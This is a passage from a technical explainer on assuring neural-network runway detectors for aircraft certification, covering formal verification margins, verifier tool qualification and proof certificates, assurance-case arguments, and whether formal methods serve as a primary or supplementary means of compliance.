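A wide margin between the proven bound and the required limit makes it easier to apply the proof to the onboard program. Suppose the limit is two pixels, the verifier proves that the box edges move by at most 1.8, and the onboard program's output never differs from the verified model's by more than 0.1. The edges then stay within 1.9 pixels, which meets the limit. The 0.1 bound has to hold for every image in the set, but comparing the two programs on test images gives only the largest difference among the images tested.

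Compression can cause larger differences than rounding. If a developer stores weights between −1 and 1 using 256 values, each weight can be wrong by about 0.004. For a node that adds up 1,024 inputs of up to 1, the errors could total about 4 in the worst case, although they usually mostly cancel. The simplest remedy is to compress the network first and then verify the compressed weights, so that the proof only has to allow for rounding during the calculation. Agogino and colleagues describe a method that goes further by translating the trained model into a C program and analysing that. The method counts how many inputs lead to each outcome, which also gets harder as the network grows.

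The onboard software also has to prepare images the same way the team did during verification. Otherwise, properties verified during qualification may no longer hold in flight, as Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a GE Aerospace report for the FAA. If the software resizes images with a slightly different method, the network receives images outside the verified set from the first frame. Conventional software assurance can catch this kind of error because resizing has exact requirements.

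### Trusting the verifier

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a software tool whose output nobody checks. It has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A compiler can insert errors into the aircraft's program, so it would need a strict level if the applicant relied on it without checking its output. A verifier can only miss an error that is already there, so at DAL C it needs only TQL-5, even if the applicant uses its proofs to justify skipping other checks. At DAL A and B, using the proofs to skip other checks would raise the verifier to TQL-4.

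For TQL-5, the applicant specifies what the tool has to do and shows, mainly through tests, that it does this in actual use. This is a fairly weak check for a verifier, because testing it on a set of small networks with known answers would expose crude mistakes but not a bug that causes one false proof in 10,000. The contradictory answers in the 2025 competition make such bugs plausible, although rounding may explain some of the contradictions.

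The applicant can reduce this problem by making the verifier write down its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. The network with two ReLUs from the explanation of verifiers shows how this works. Its output is f = y₁ − 2y₂, and the claim is that f never exceeds 0.6. In the branch where x is at least 0, the first unit gives y₁ = x, and the second satisfies two inequalities:

y₂ ≥ 0

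y₂ ≥ x − 0.5

Adding them gives 2y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so f = x − 2y₂ ≤ 0.5, which is below the limit. The verifier only has to record that each inequality is used once. In the other branch, both units are off and f = 0. A checker can repeat these additions without any record of how the verifier chose the branches or found the combination of inequalities.

Marabou, which Elboher and colleagues ran on the Airbus classifier, can produce certificates of this kind. If a checker confirms every certificate, the applicant can qualify the checker instead of the verifier. The checker can be short enough for conventional review and can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. However, certificates can be very large, because each needs an entry for every branch and a difficult query may have many branches.

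A certificate also can't show that the query was right. If a verifier receives pixel bounds that are too narrow, as could have happened before Durand and colleagues corrected their code, a checker will still accept a valid proof, even though that proof doesn't cover all the images it should.

### Joining proofs, tests and monitors in one argument

An assurance case organises all this evidence. It starts with a main claim, such as "the detector is acceptably safe for its intended use", and divides it into smaller claims until each one has evidence. Its main benefit for proofs is that their assumptions also become claims, so "the brightness changes by no more than 0.05" would appear in the argument with its own evidence.

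The GE report builds such an argument on three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely describe what the users want.
- Correctness: the implementation meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

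The brightness proof would support Correctness, and the evidence for its limits would support Intent. Innocuity is the hardest of the three because no one can tell which parts of a network the requirements call for. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an accident and to counter each one with requirements on either the network or the equipment that receives its output. They admit that it is hard to prove the list is complete.

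The argument is applied to a hypothetical DAL A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network. A filter in front of each network rejects unusual images. The flight management system compares the three results and announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The example network was trained on 179,327 simulated images, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels so that its original developers could analyse the network with Marabou. Its average squared error was four to six times as high on night images as in the other conditions. Comparing the results of three networks can miss errors they share. If darkness pushes all three towards the same wrong answer, they won't disagree, so there will be no warning. Two networks with the same error could also outvote a third that is right.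 Paul and colleagues chose redundancy only as a simple illustration.

A proof could also support the argument's claims about robustness. To prevent failures caused by noise or distortion, the argument requires the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output. A team could meet this data requirement and still end up with a fragile network. A verifier could check the finished network, but the argument doesn't prescribe any particular method for supporting its claims.

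Like EASA, they require separate data for developing and qualifying a network. Engineers who add counterexamples to the training set therefore can't use the same photographs to produce the certified share in the final file.

The list of evidence by Agogino and colleagues covers the operating conditions, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification of a learned component. Formal methods appear in several places on it, including some that don't involve the network. For example, a team might require the detector to output a box whenever a runway is visible, and to output nothing when visibility is below 4 km. The two requirements conflict if the runway is 2 km away and visibility is 3 km. A program can find such conflicts before anyone trains a network. The list also includes monitors generated from formal requirements, and whole-system analyses that replace the network with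 measured error rates. The NASA report does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

### Evidence for a runway detector at DAL C

The table illustrates how the parts could fit together for a detector that assists a pilot and whose failures are classified as no worse than major. It does not list requirements from an authority.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproved |
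|---|---|---|
| A wrong box has no worse than a major effect | Safety assessment and simulator trials with pilots | That a pilot will notice every dangerous error in time |
| The images represent the ODD | Counts by distance, angle and light; review by specialists | That they include every background and surface that matters |
| The detector finds the runway often enough | Tests on real approaches to airports absent from training | The failure rate at airports or in conditions outside the sample |
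| Each box edge stays within two pixels when brightness changes by up to 0.05 | Proofs around a separate set of photographs, with all timeouts and counterexamples reported | The same property for images between and beyond those photographs |
| The limits of 0.05 and two pixels are right | Camera measurements, flight recordings and the crop margin | That service will bring no larger or different changes |
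| The onboard program matches the verified model | Proofs on the compressed weights, an allowance for rounding, and conventional software assurance | Differences that the allowance doesn't cover |
| The proofs are correct | A qualified verifier or a qualified certificate checker | That every query expresses the intended requirement |
| Unfamiliar images don't lead to guidance | Monitor tests with fog, darkness and other scenes | Detection of unfamiliar scenes that look normal to the monitor |

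The fourth row contains the only mathematical proof about the detector's behaviour. If that proof failed, the applicant would lose evidence of stability but could still present test results. The proof could not make up for a failure in the third row, because a stable detector can still miss runways.

### A main means of compliance or a supplement

Some aviation engineers want formal methods to have a central role. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) read EASA's guidance as advocating them as a means of compliance both during model development and when verifying the final model. According to Cofer, ForMuLA proposed them as an anticipated means of compliance for several key objectives. The case for a central role is strongest for unintended behaviour, because tests on chosen images can't rule it out.

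Cofer thinks full assurance could support even DAL A for small networks with a few numerical inputs and known ranges, but he explicitly excludes images. He expects the highest assurance levels to remain out of reach for complex networks for some time. He expressed this view in 2023, and MLEAP's assessment a year later and the results on aircraft images since then support it.

Levy and Perl, who propose a statistical approach to certification, are more dismissive of formal verification, calling it computationally intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. This is too strong as a general claim, because verifiers have settled queries about the Airbus classifier and much larger networks. But a full-size runway detector under realistic noise or camera movement is still far beyond published results, so their conclusion is close to right for this application. They also object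 that the method needs access to the network's architecture and weights. That is a smaller obstacle in aviation, where the applicant has to document the model anyway, though it could matter to a company that buys a detector from a supplier.

Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete and scalable. For a camera system, the practical choice may therefore be to use proofs as a main means of compliance for the controller, the corner check and other parts with a few numerical inputs. For the network that reads the image, proofs would supplement testing.
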